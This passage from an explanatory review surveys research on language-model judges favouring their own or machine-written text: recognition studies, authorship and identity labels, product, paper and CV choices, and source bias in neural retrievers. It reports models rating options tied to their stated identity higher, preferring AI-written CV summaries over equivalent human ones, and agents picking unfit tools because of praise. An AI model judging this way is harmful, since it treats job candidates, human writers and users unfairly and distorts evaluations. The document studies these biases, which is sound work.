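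Bai and colleagues argue that if models are this bad at recognising their own text, recognition is unlikely to be the main cause of self-preference. They think familiar patterns of style are a more plausible cause. However, they tested models on one text at a time, which Panickssery and colleagues had found to be harder for models than comparing two. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship. A model could therefore respond differently to its own text even if it cannot identify that text or has been trained not to claim it.

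*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Five assistant models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Large models' predictions therefore carry some information about whether a text is their own. But lower entropy may just be another sign of familiarity, and these measurements do not show that models use this information when they judge text.

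### Hiding the author

Panickssery and colleagues suggested testing their hypothesis further by altering a model's text so that the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the model still prefers it. Mahbub and Feng did this with the two-word synonym swaps described earlier, which made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. They also found that when a judge's own answer was wrong, its choice of which answer it had written correlated at 0.63 with its choice of which was better.

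The swaps lowered recognition too, which fits the recognition account. But for the four judges with published figures, the changes in recognition do not match the changes in verdicts very well:

| Judge | Recognition before swap (%) | Recognition after swap (%) | Chose rival's right answer before swap (%) | Chose rival's right answer after swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 8.3 | 7.1 | 26.8 | 33.5 |
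| Kimi K2 | 67.0 | 65.9 | 28.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2 | 72.9 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2 | 42.8 | 60.6 | 63.9 |

The recognition columns cover all comparisons, and the other two cover only those in which the judge's own answer was wrong. Before the synonym swaps, Mistral Small rarely identified its own answer, yet it chose its own wrong answer 73% of the time. After the swaps, its recognition fell by about one point, while its verdicts improved more than any other judge's. The synonyms must have affected its verdicts in some way that its answers about authorship don't reflect, possibly by changing how familiar the text was.

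The same mismatch appears in one of Mahbub and Feng's programming comparisons. They had an outside model rewrite the judge's faulty programs in a different coding style, without changing their output. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty programs with GPT-3.5's working ones, it chose the working program 23% of the time before the rewrite and 55% after, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. But recognition fell in most of the other comparisons, and the samples were small.

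Disguising the author can make a judge less accurate, because the judge may also become less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right. Across all pairs with exactly one right answer, the synonym swaps raised accuracy for six of the nine judges, by up to 5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

Recognition increased along with self-preference when the judge paraphrased its rival's answer. Mahbub and Feng's explanation for those verdicts is that the judge relied on whether it agreed with an answer. This would account for both increases, since a judge can prefer an answer that reaches its own conclusion and also identify it as its own.

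On this view, disguising the author cannot eliminate self-preference, because a judge's verdict will always depend partly on what it believes is right. Mahbub and Feng suggest aiming instead to keep judges from relying too heavily on their prior beliefs.

### Labels on story ideas

The effect of authorship is easier to study when the judge's own work does not contain its own wording. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* therefore had models select story ideas instead of writing. Ten models each saw 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and picked the 20 that would be most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the parts depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling.

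The selections reflected the models' different preferences, although they had no distinctive wording. A simple statistical classifier correctly identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In the first experiment, the judges were not told which model had made each selection. Across all ten judges, they scored their own selections an estimated 0.18 points higher, after adjusting for how high each judge's scores tended to be and how highly each model's selections scored in general. Excluding Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same few scores, reduced the difference to 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

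It makes sense to exclude such judges, because a judge that gives almost every selection a 6 will seem to overrate its own if the other judges think they deserve a 4, even though it treats all selections alike. As a check, the researchers kept all ten judges but allowed the size of the bias to vary between them. The average was still 0.18, but the interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44. So the experiment found no reliable self-preference on average, though this second analysis can't rule out a moderate amount. The estimated bias also varied widely between judges, so some may favour their own selections while others do the reverse.

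The researchers treat this result as evidence against familiarity, because they expect a judge to find its own selections the most familiar. The result is a weak test of the previous section's perplexity account. They did not measure perplexity, and all the selections used sentences from the same pool in random order. A model's habit of choosing certain sentences together may have little effect on how well it predicts their words.

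In the second experiment, the researchers told the judges whether each selection was their own or another model's, though not always truthfully. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally in the first experiment. The judge then scored each selection separately, sometimes labelled "your own selection" and sometimes labelled as the work of "another language model". The labels named no model, so reputation could not directly explain the results.

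| Who made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's, by 0.43 points on average. The true source made almost no difference. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores with the "own" label and lower scores with the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably changed their scores only for the "own" label, which raised them. GPT-5.5 reliably changed its scores only for the "other" label, which lowered them. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label, but the drop was smaller with "own".

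The label may have given the judge reasons besides loyalty to favour the selection. The prompt also said that the 20 ideas had earlier been chosen as the most useful for a story, so a judge told that it had made this choice had some reason to think the selection met its own standards. It may also have been trying to stay consistent with its supposed earlier choice.

The researchers repeated the labelling experiment with research proposals, which a model that was not among the judges had first rewritten in a similar style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised scores by 0.20 for overall quality, 0.24 for novelty and 0.21 for excitement, but lowered them by 0.12 for feasibility. It had no reliable effect on scores for expected effectiveness. A general tendency to favour one's own work would not predict the lower feasibility scores.

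Labels that name models can have different effects. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues, in which the name Claude raised scores from three commercial judges and the name Gemini lowered them. This made Claude appear to favour itself and Gemini appear to disfavour itself, although both responded to the names in the same way. The direction of the effect can also depend on the text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label attributed it to a rival.

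### Told to be another model

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed what models were told about themselves. Most of their 72 experiments used a word-association task. A model sees two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and writes one of them after each word in a list that mixes pleasant words like "peace" with unpleasant ones like "war". A model that always puts its own name beside the pleasant words and its rival's beside the unpleasant ones scores 100%, and one with no bias scores 50%.

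GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98% when used through their public websites. But when the researchers used GPT-4o through its developer interface, its scores fell to about 50%. The website appears to add a hidden instruction that begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT. Without this instruction, GPT-4o identified itself so unreliably that it answered "Claude 2.0" when asked which version of Claude it was.

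This let Lehr and colleagues use one line in the prompt to assign each model either its true identity or a rival's. The table shows how much each model favoured its true name over the rival's.

| Identity in the prompt | GPT-4o, GPT over Gemini | GPT-4o, GPT over Claude | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over GPT | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini over Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 51.3% | | |
| True identity | 94.3% | 91.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
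| The rival's identity | 0.2% | 0.4% | 55.6% | 11.8% |

The bias followed the stated identity in every comparison except one, in which Gemini was told it was GPT and showed almost no bias either way. A false identity also weakened or reversed the bias in models from four other families. The effect appeared even with an invented model called Kingo, which could not have had a reputation. It also extended to the companies behind the models. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 10% of the time when told it was Gemini. Fame also mattered in comparisons of the companies' chief executives. GPT-4o associated Google's Sundar Pichai with more pleasant words than OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity, but the gap was smaller when it was told it was ChatGPT.

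Lehr and colleagues then tested three decisions with practical consequences. Posing as clients, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate an applicant for a marketing job who praised one model and dismissed another, a security program that ran on one of the models, and the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave higher ratings to the option associated with their stated identity. All four exceptions came from Gemini when it had been told its true identity. In three it showed no clear preference, and in the fourth it rated a chatbot based on Claude as slightly safer than one based on Gemini.

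The differences were much smaller than in the word task, often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to the applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. The scores were 5.05 and 5.12 when it was told it was Gemini. The largest gap was 0.55 points, between GPT-4o's ratings of the two medical chatbots when it was told it was Gemini. A difference of this size could decide which of two closely rated candidates is chosen, but it would rarely be enough to get a poor one chosen.

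Lehr and colleagues think the models were not simply playing the part they were given, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased made little difference. They also found that both GPT-4o and Gemini associated words like "me" with good things when the prompt gave no identity. But a model told that it is ChatGPT may still be imitating how a company's assistant would write about its maker's products, and a person playing such an assistant might remain biased even when told to be neutral. The experiments show that the stated identity causes the bias, but they do not establish whether it does so through role-play.

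### Stated identity and predictable text

A preference for predictable text cannot easily explain these label effects, because changing only the label leaves the text's words, style and quality the same. A label placed before a text could still make its words more or less predictable, since perplexity depends on context. But then the label "your own selection" should help most when it is true, because it would make the ideas the judge usually picks more predictable. A false label would do this for the wrong ideas. In the story experiment, true and false labels had almost the same effect, with a difference of only 0.01 points that could easily be due to chance.

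The identity experiments have even less to do with a preference for predictable text, because the models were rating job applicants and software rather than text they had written. If GPT-4o favours the Gemini-powered chatbot when told that it is Gemini, its training on its own style of writing explains little of that preference.

Label effects do not, however, show that recognition causes self-preference when there are no labels. For that, the judge would have to work out the authorship itself. Suppose its score rises in proportion to how strongly it believes it wrote a text. Let $L$ be the full effect of the label, $r$ the probability the judge gives to having written its own text, and $w$ the probability it gives to having written someone else's. Recognition then adds

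$$L(r - w)$$

to the advantage of its own text. With the label effect of 0.43 from the story experiment, and the 73.5% accuracy that GPT-4 had in comparing summaries (so that $r$ is roughly 0.735 and $w$ 0.265), this comes to about 0.20 points on a seven-point scale. For a judge that claims other models' text as readily as its own, it comes to zero, however strongly the judge responds to a label.

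## Do models favour their own text or machine-written text in general?

A model that picks its own summary over a person's may favour its own writing or machine-written text in general. To tell which, researchers have to see how other models choose between the same two texts.

### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models act as shopping and research assistants. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products (online shop listings), 100 scientific papers (abstracts) and 250 films (Wikipedia plot summaries). GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote a description of every item. The same five models then chose between a human-written and a machine-written description of the same item, in both orders. The prompt asked which product to recommend, which paper to use in a literature review or which film to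 buy, as if they were different items.

The researchers tried to keep the facts the same in the original and machine-written texts. GPT-4 reduced each shop listing to a list of features, and the models wrote new listings from that list. The models wrote abstracts from the full paper, with a word limit to match the original. For films, they received only the title and year, so their summaries drew on training data and could differ in content from Wikipedia's.

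Models might choose machine-written descriptions because those descriptions are better. Laurito and colleagues therefore gave 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, the same pairs to choose from for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions, without telling them which descriptions were machine-written. They count as bias only how much more often models chose machine-written text than people did.

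| Item | Writer | People chose the machine-written text | Models chose the machine-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap was very large for products, modest for papers, and absent for films described by GPT-3.5. Six people are too few to measure human preferences precisely, and the researchers call this comparison preliminary, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a 53-point gap.

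In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether models' preference for machine-written text was bias against humans. The models were not told who wrote each text, so they may have responded to style. The amateur human writing may also have been less polished, and preferring text that communicates effectively is not necessarily prejudice.

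Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts typically write shop listings and abstracts, and that the human comparison was meant to detect real differences in quality. They accepted that the models might be reacting to style, through a "halo effect" in which an AI-like description makes the product seem better. They argued that this is still a mistake, because prose style is poor evidence about a product, and that it harms people in the same way, because sellers who can't pay for AI writing help would lose business to those who can.

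### The own-model premium

Because the same five models wrote and chose, the results for each kind of item form a table of five writers by five choosers. A smaller example shows how to read one. Suppose models A and B choose machine-written text over human text at these rates:

| | Chooser A | Chooser B |
|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 85% | 80% |
| Text by B | 65% | 60% |

On average, the models choose their own text 72.5% of the time and each other's equally often, so neither favours text because it wrote it. Model A chooses its own text much more often than model B's, but B also chooses A's text 20 points more often than its own, so both prefer A's text. A also chooses machine-written text by either model 5 points more often than B does. These two differences account for the whole table.

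Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this idea to 21,828 choices from the study's public records. Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of choices in which chooser $j$ picks writer $i$'s text over the human text. Then

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is the appeal of the writer's text to all choosers, $b_j$ is the chooser's general liking for machine-written text, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The term $[i=j]$ is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the own-model premium. In a complete table, it equals the average of the own-text cells minus the average of the rest.

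| Item | Own text chosen | Other models' text chosen | Own-model premium | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

To check whether chance could produce a premium this large, Żatuchin reassigned the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these gave a combined premium of at least +0.019. In 4 of 15 cases, the model that wrote the text preferred it more strongly than the other models did, and chance alone would give about 3.

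A test of this design would detect a true premium of 5 percentage points 97% of the time and a 3.4-point premium 80% of the time, but it could easily miss a 2-point premium. Even so, any average premium among these models is probably far smaller than the shared effect, since the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. However, $\gamma$ is an average, so it would be near zero if two models favoured their own text and two disfavoured it by the same amount.

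Position bias also distorts individual results. When Llama judged its own product descriptions, order alone decided its choice on 72% of items, compared with 26% when it judged other models' descriptions. This made Llama appear to disfavour its own text by 19.5 points. Among items where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured its own text by 1.9 points. Across the four cases Żatuchin could check this way, position bias had almost no effect on the average comparison.

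Żatuchin declares a commercial interest. The author's company, Rankfor.AI, measures how AI systems describe brands, and its business depends partly on whether models have the same preferences. The data are public, so others can repeat the calculation. A bigger limitation is that all five models date from before 2025. The study also never compares two models' texts side by side. Ansari and colleagues did make such comparisons in their medical rankings, where all eight of the newer models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked them.

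### When a model's text repeats its beliefs

Żatuchin found a much larger premium in a table from an earlier paper, *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024). In that study, a model received a question and two passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. The table covers questions the model had answered correctly when given only the Wikipedia passage and wrongly when given only the machine-written one. One question in the study was which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967. The machine-written passage named Karachi, while the Wikipedia passage described a temporary move to Rawalpindi, the correct answer.

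Let $g$ be the share of answers that match the machine-written passage and $r$ the share that match Wikipedia. Tan and colleagues measure the bias as

$$\frac{g-r}{g+r}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. A perfect reader would score −1 on these questions. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 averaged 0.595 with their own passages and 0.447 with other models' passages, for an own-model premium of +0.148. Since this scale is two units wide, the premium corresponds to about 7 percentage points in the share of answers that follow the machine-written passage.

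Some of this may be a family effect, like the one in judge panels. The average bias was 0.555 when GPT-4 read GPT-3.5's passages or one Llama read the other's, close to the figure for models reading their own text. It was 0.393 when the two models came from different families.

A more basic problem is that models also tend to favour text they agree with. A model that has learned that Karachi was the capital will say so in its own passage, but it might favour another writer's passage just as much if that passage also names Karachi. In this experiment, the passage a model wrote is nearly always the one it agrees with. The product descriptions in *AI–AI bias* are less affected, because both versions present largely the same facts.

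Tan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of belief by asking each model the questions without any passage and keeping only those where its answer differed from the answers in both passages. The own-model premium is still about +0.10 on the remaining questions from one of their two collections, which suggests that agreement with a model's stated answer is not the whole cause. But a model that assigns similar probabilities to two dates might give one when asked directly and the other when writing a passage, so belief could still affect its preference.

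The questions also differ from cell to cell. GPT-4 had 763 qualifying questions with its own passages and 1,627 with passages from the smaller Llama. GPT-4 wrote something misleading on each of the 763, so it may be especially likely to get them wrong again.

### Choosing between job candidates

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) had models choose between job candidates. The researchers took 2,245 CVs that people wrote before language models were in wide use, removed the short summary from each, and had nine models write a new one from the rest of the CV. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's and said which candidate was stronger. Both summaries described the same candidate, just as both descriptions in *AI–AI bias* were of the same product.

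The study measures bias as the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the other one. GPT-4o had a bias of 82 points, which corresponds to choosing its own summary about 91% of the time. Six of the nine models had biases of 67 to 82 points after statistical controls. Mistral-7B had a bias of 28 points, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had 12, and the 1-billion-parameter version had none.

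These controls for quality cover length, tone, types of word and similarity to the rest of the CV, but not how impressive the facts are. A model writing from the whole CV could add a degree or a second language that the candidate had left out of their own summary. The judge had no access to the rest of the CV, so the fuller summary would be good evidence of a stronger candidate.

Xu and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a second version, where the models only polished the person's summary and were told not to add or remove anything. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 points to about 49, so it still chose its own version about three times in four. GPT-4-turbo's barely changed, from 67 to about 63. Eighteen people also compared summaries, and the three models in that test consistently chose their own versions even where the people preferred the human-written one.

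Comparisons between models' summaries showed a different pattern. Before any controls, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both favoured DeepSeek's summaries over GPT-4o's, by 28 and 39 points respectively. After the controls, DeepSeek still favoured its own by 12 to 16 points, GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's, and Llama 3.3 70B had almost no bias either way. None of the models significantly favoured its own text over another model's when human ratings were the standard.

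The researchers also simulated shortlists. Five candidates each entered twice, once with their own summary and once with the judge's, and the judge picked four of the ten entries. Depending on the occupation, entries with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list.

Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the summaries cut GPT-4o's bias to 61 points and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Xu and colleagues designed this instruction to disrupt self-recognition, but it mentions AI writing in general, so it would also counter a preference for any machine-written text.

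### What could produce a shared taste

Later models also appear to share a preference for machine-written text. In *LLM-REVal* (2025, since updated with 2026 models), Li, Gu and colleagues had DeepSeek models write research papers on the same topics as 100 human submissions to a machine learning conference. As reviewers, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored the machine-written papers higher, but human readers did not prefer them. The DeepSeek models had predicted their experimental results instead of running the experiments, though the reviewers had no direct way of knowing this.

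Raw peer-review scores can make leniency towards weak papers look like favouritism towards AI-assisted ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. At one conference, reviewers who used AI scored human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. After controlling for quality, the researchers found that reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and that more of the AI-assisted papers were weak.

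One explanation for a shared preference is that models favour familiar text. If models trained on similar data find similar text predictable, each would favour other models' writing as well as its own, though usually its own somewhat more.

The size of this extra advantage depends on how much more predictable a model finds its own text. Suppose a model's average log loss is 2.5 on human descriptions, 1.4 on other models' and 0.7 on its own. The last two are close to the figures Awuni and colleagues found for answers from other families and from the judge itself. Suppose also that the log odds of choosing a machine-written text are proportional to how much lower its log loss is than the human text's. If the model picks other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, the rate for products, it should pick its own 88% of the time. Żatuchin's test would very probably have detected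 a difference of that size. If the model's log loss on its own text were 1.3 instead, the difference would be only 2 points, which the test could easily miss. Familiarity could therefore explain the shared preference if these models found each other's descriptions almost as predictable as their own, but neither study measured perplexity.

Post-training could produce the same pattern if developers reward different models for similar traits, such as a confident tone or an orderly list of benefits. It may also have produced GPT-4's preference for disclaimers.

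A third possibility is that models favour machine-written text because it is clearer or more useful. The Wikipedia passages in the question-answering study often ended mid-thought. When Tan and colleagues cut off the machine-written passages in the same way, Llama 2 13B's bias towards them on one collection fell from 0.61 to 0.22, and GPT-3.5's from 0.75 to 0.48. Much of the bias therefore seems to have been a preference for complete passages. Clarity explains the product results less convincingly, since people mostly chose the human-written descriptions, although models may give thoroughness more weight than shoppers do.

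### Choosing a product through its description

In *AI–AI bias*, the models chose between two descriptions of the same product, so their choices depended on the text, even though recommending a product looks more like a preference about the world than grading an essay does.

These choices could come from a model that cared which product the buyer received and took polished prose as a sign of a better one, or from a model that cared nothing about the purchase and picked whichever description read more smoothly. Laurito and colleagues recognise a similar ambiguity between treating machine-like prose as evidence of quality and simply preferring it. Both would be faults in a shopping assistant, but neither requires the model to want one product sold rather than another. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which adapts human choice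 experiments to language models, likewise cautions that its results do not imply that the models hold preferences.

Learning more requires experiments in which the description favours one product and the facts favour another. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) did this with agents that choose software tools from listings by the tools' providers. Adding heavy praise such as "world-class" raised a tool's share of the picks by about 43 percentage points in both models tested. Praise also drew agents towards tools that could not do the job the user had asked for, when it appeared beside a numerical limit that ruled those tools out. An agent that wanted to complete the job could still make this error by misjudging what the tool could do, so a further test would state the consequences of each choice plainly and check whether praise still affected the choice.

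## Does the bias come from prediction training or from later training?

Almost every judge described so far had gone through both prediction training and post-training, so either stage could have produced its biases. The obvious test is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Such comparisons are rare, partly because base models are poor at following judging instructions, and poor judging can look like bias.

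### Base models as judges

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of several models on everyday requests. They measured bias with a DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate an outside panel gives them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points in its base version and 0.2 in its post-trained version. At face value, prediction training created a large bias and post-training removed it.

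As with the smallest Qwen model, though, a high score may come from poor judging instead of bias. The prompts also differed, because the base models saw two worked examples of a judgment before each question and the post-trained models saw none.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a study of how well judges apply written criteria. Its base models, including some with 12 billion parameters, could not do the task at all. Post-training therefore made the models able to judge while also changing their knowledge or preferences, so the paper draws no conclusion about post-training from the difference between base and post-trained models.

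### How a retriever learns

Researchers have separated the effects of the training stages more successfully in neural retrievers, which search engines use to find relevant documents. A retriever uses a network called an encoder to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings. It usually scores a document's relevance by multiplying the document's embedding and the query's embedding entry by entry and adding up the results.

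Many encoders start out as BERT, a Google model trained by masked language modelling, which means predicting hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. As in next-token prediction, the text is fixed. Developers then fine-tune the encoder on queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, most often from a large public collection called MS MARCO. Before this fine-tuning, some retrievers also learn to match related texts without human relevance labels.

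Fully trained retrievers often rank a language model's rewrite of a document above the human original, even when both have the same content. Researchers call this source bias.

### The case for perplexity

In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that low perplexity causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Rewrites made at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was below −0.8 in all three collections they tested.

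The rewrites might still have differed slightly in meaning, so Wang and colleagues drew a causal graph of what could affect the retriever's score. In the graph, a document's perplexity depends on its meaning and on whether a person or a model wrote it. The document's true relevance depends on its meaning and the query. The score should depend only on true relevance, but the graph also has an arrow from perplexity to the score, which represents the bias.

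To measure that arrow, they used a two-stage regression. Let $S_d$ be 1 if a model wrote document $d$ and 0 if a person did. The first stage predicts the document's perplexity $P_d$ from its source alone, and the second predicts the relevance score $\hat{R}_{q,d}$ for query $q$ from that predicted perplexity:

$$P_d = \beta_1 S_d + \tilde{P}_d, \qquad \hat{R}_{q,d} = \beta_2\,(\hat{\beta}_1 S_d) + \tilde{R}_{q,d}$$

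The terms $\tilde{P}_d$ and $\tilde{R}_{q,d}$ are what the regression leaves unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the estimated change in score when perplexity rises by one. The table lists $\beta_2$ for six retrievers and marks results significant at the 5% level with an asterisk.

| Retriever | DL19 (general web search) | TREC-COVID (medicine) | SCIDOCS (scientific papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
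| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | 2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Sixteen of the 18 estimates are negative, including all ten significant ones. Their sizes cannot be compared between retrievers because each retriever scores on its own scale.

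These estimates depend on the strong assumption that a document's source affects its score only through perplexity. Since the source has two values, $\beta_2$ is the average gap in score between machine-written and human documents, divided by the average gap in perplexity. If machine-written documents score 0.5 higher and have a perplexity 5 points lower, $\beta_2$ is −0.1, whatever caused the higher scores. Rewriting can also change a document's length and choice of words, and the regression would count any effect of those changes as an effect of perplexity.

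Wang and colleagues also corrected the scores by subtracting $\beta_2 P_d$ from each one. This usually reduced the bias and sometimes reversed it. On DL19, ANCE went from favouring machine-written documents by 21% to favouring human-written ones by 35%. However, a penalty on any feature typical of machine-written text would have a similar effect, so the correction is weak evidence that perplexity is the cause.

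Their theoretical argument links the bias directly to prediction training. Let $L_{\text{pred}}$ be the encoder's loss when predicting a document's words, $L_{\text{ret}}$ its loss on the retrieval task (which falls as the relevance score rises), and $e$ the document's embedding. Under certain assumptions,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ret}}}{\partial e} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial e}$$

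where every entry of $K$ is positive and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A small change to one entry of the embedding that makes the words easier to predict would therefore also raise the relevance score.

One assumption is that the embeddings of a query and a relevant document point in the same direction. Another is that the weights of the word-prediction layer have a convenient mathematical form. The most important assumption for this question is that the encoder still matches its old word-prediction layer after fine-tuning. This assumes that the link to prediction survives later training, which is much of what is in dispute.

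### Following the bias through training

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, point out that earlier studies tested only finished retrievers. They chose four retrievers that work even before training on relevance labels and tested each one at that stage. They then fine-tuned copies on MS MARCO, on human passages from the test collection's subject area, or on Llama 2 rewrites of those passages.

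The table shows how much better each retriever ranked the human versions of relevant passages than the machine-written versions, as a percentage of the average of the two. Negative numbers mean the retriever favoured machine-written text. SciFact contains scientific claims, and NQ320K contains questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Retriever and test collection | Before relevance labels | After MS MARCO | After human passages | After machine-written passages |
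|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
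| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before training on relevance labels, the retrievers had no consistent preference. After training on MS MARCO, they favoured machine-written text in seven of eight cases. In three cases, however, the training weakened or reversed a very strong existing preference for machine-written text, so the results are more mixed than Xion and Nejdl's claim that MS MARCO consistently moves rankings towards such text. Some of the percentages also come from retrievers that had become very inaccurate. The figure of −75.9%, for example, is based on ranking scores of 3.0 and 6.7 out of 100, compared with 21.7 and 24.3 before the training.

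The last two columns are better evidence that fine-tuning matters. Contriever strongly favoured human text on NQ320K after fine-tuning on human passages, and machine-written text after fine-tuning on rewrites of the same passages. The two fine-tuned copies had the same earlier training, so the difference must come from the fine-tuning text.

Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity directly. They attached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever's encoder, so that perplexity would reflect how predictable a passage was to that retriever. They then counted how often the lower-perplexity passage in each human–machine pair also got the higher relevance score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On SciFact, the rate was 42.2% for Contriever before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after, and the other rates were also close to chance or below it.

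This counts against a simple preference for low perplexity, but fine-tuning may have changed the encoder so much that the old layer no longer worked properly with it. The perplexities would then be mostly noise, and agreement would move towards 50% even if predictability mattered. SciFact has only 300 test queries, so the 46.1% is within sampling error of 50%, though the 42.2% probably is not.

### What relevance labels teach

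In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. They subtracted the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, giving more weight to higher positions. The score runs from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written).

The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, and significantly so in 61. Five general-purpose embedding models and three retrievers trained without relevance labels had mixed preferences. SimCSE, one of the three, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 collections.

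Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned those three retrievers on MS MARCO. Preferences moved towards machine-written text in 34 of 42 cases. In the other eight, the retriever already favoured machine-written text and came to favour it less. After fine-tuning, the retriever favoured machine-written text in 38 of the 42 cases. So fine-tuning on MS MARCO seems to give retrievers a fairly mild preference for machine-written text, whatever they preferred before.

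The likely reason is that relevant passages in MS MARCO differ from other passages in style as well as content. They have lower perplexity on average and slightly rarer words, and Huang and colleagues found that machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to associate this style with relevance will favour machine-written text, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

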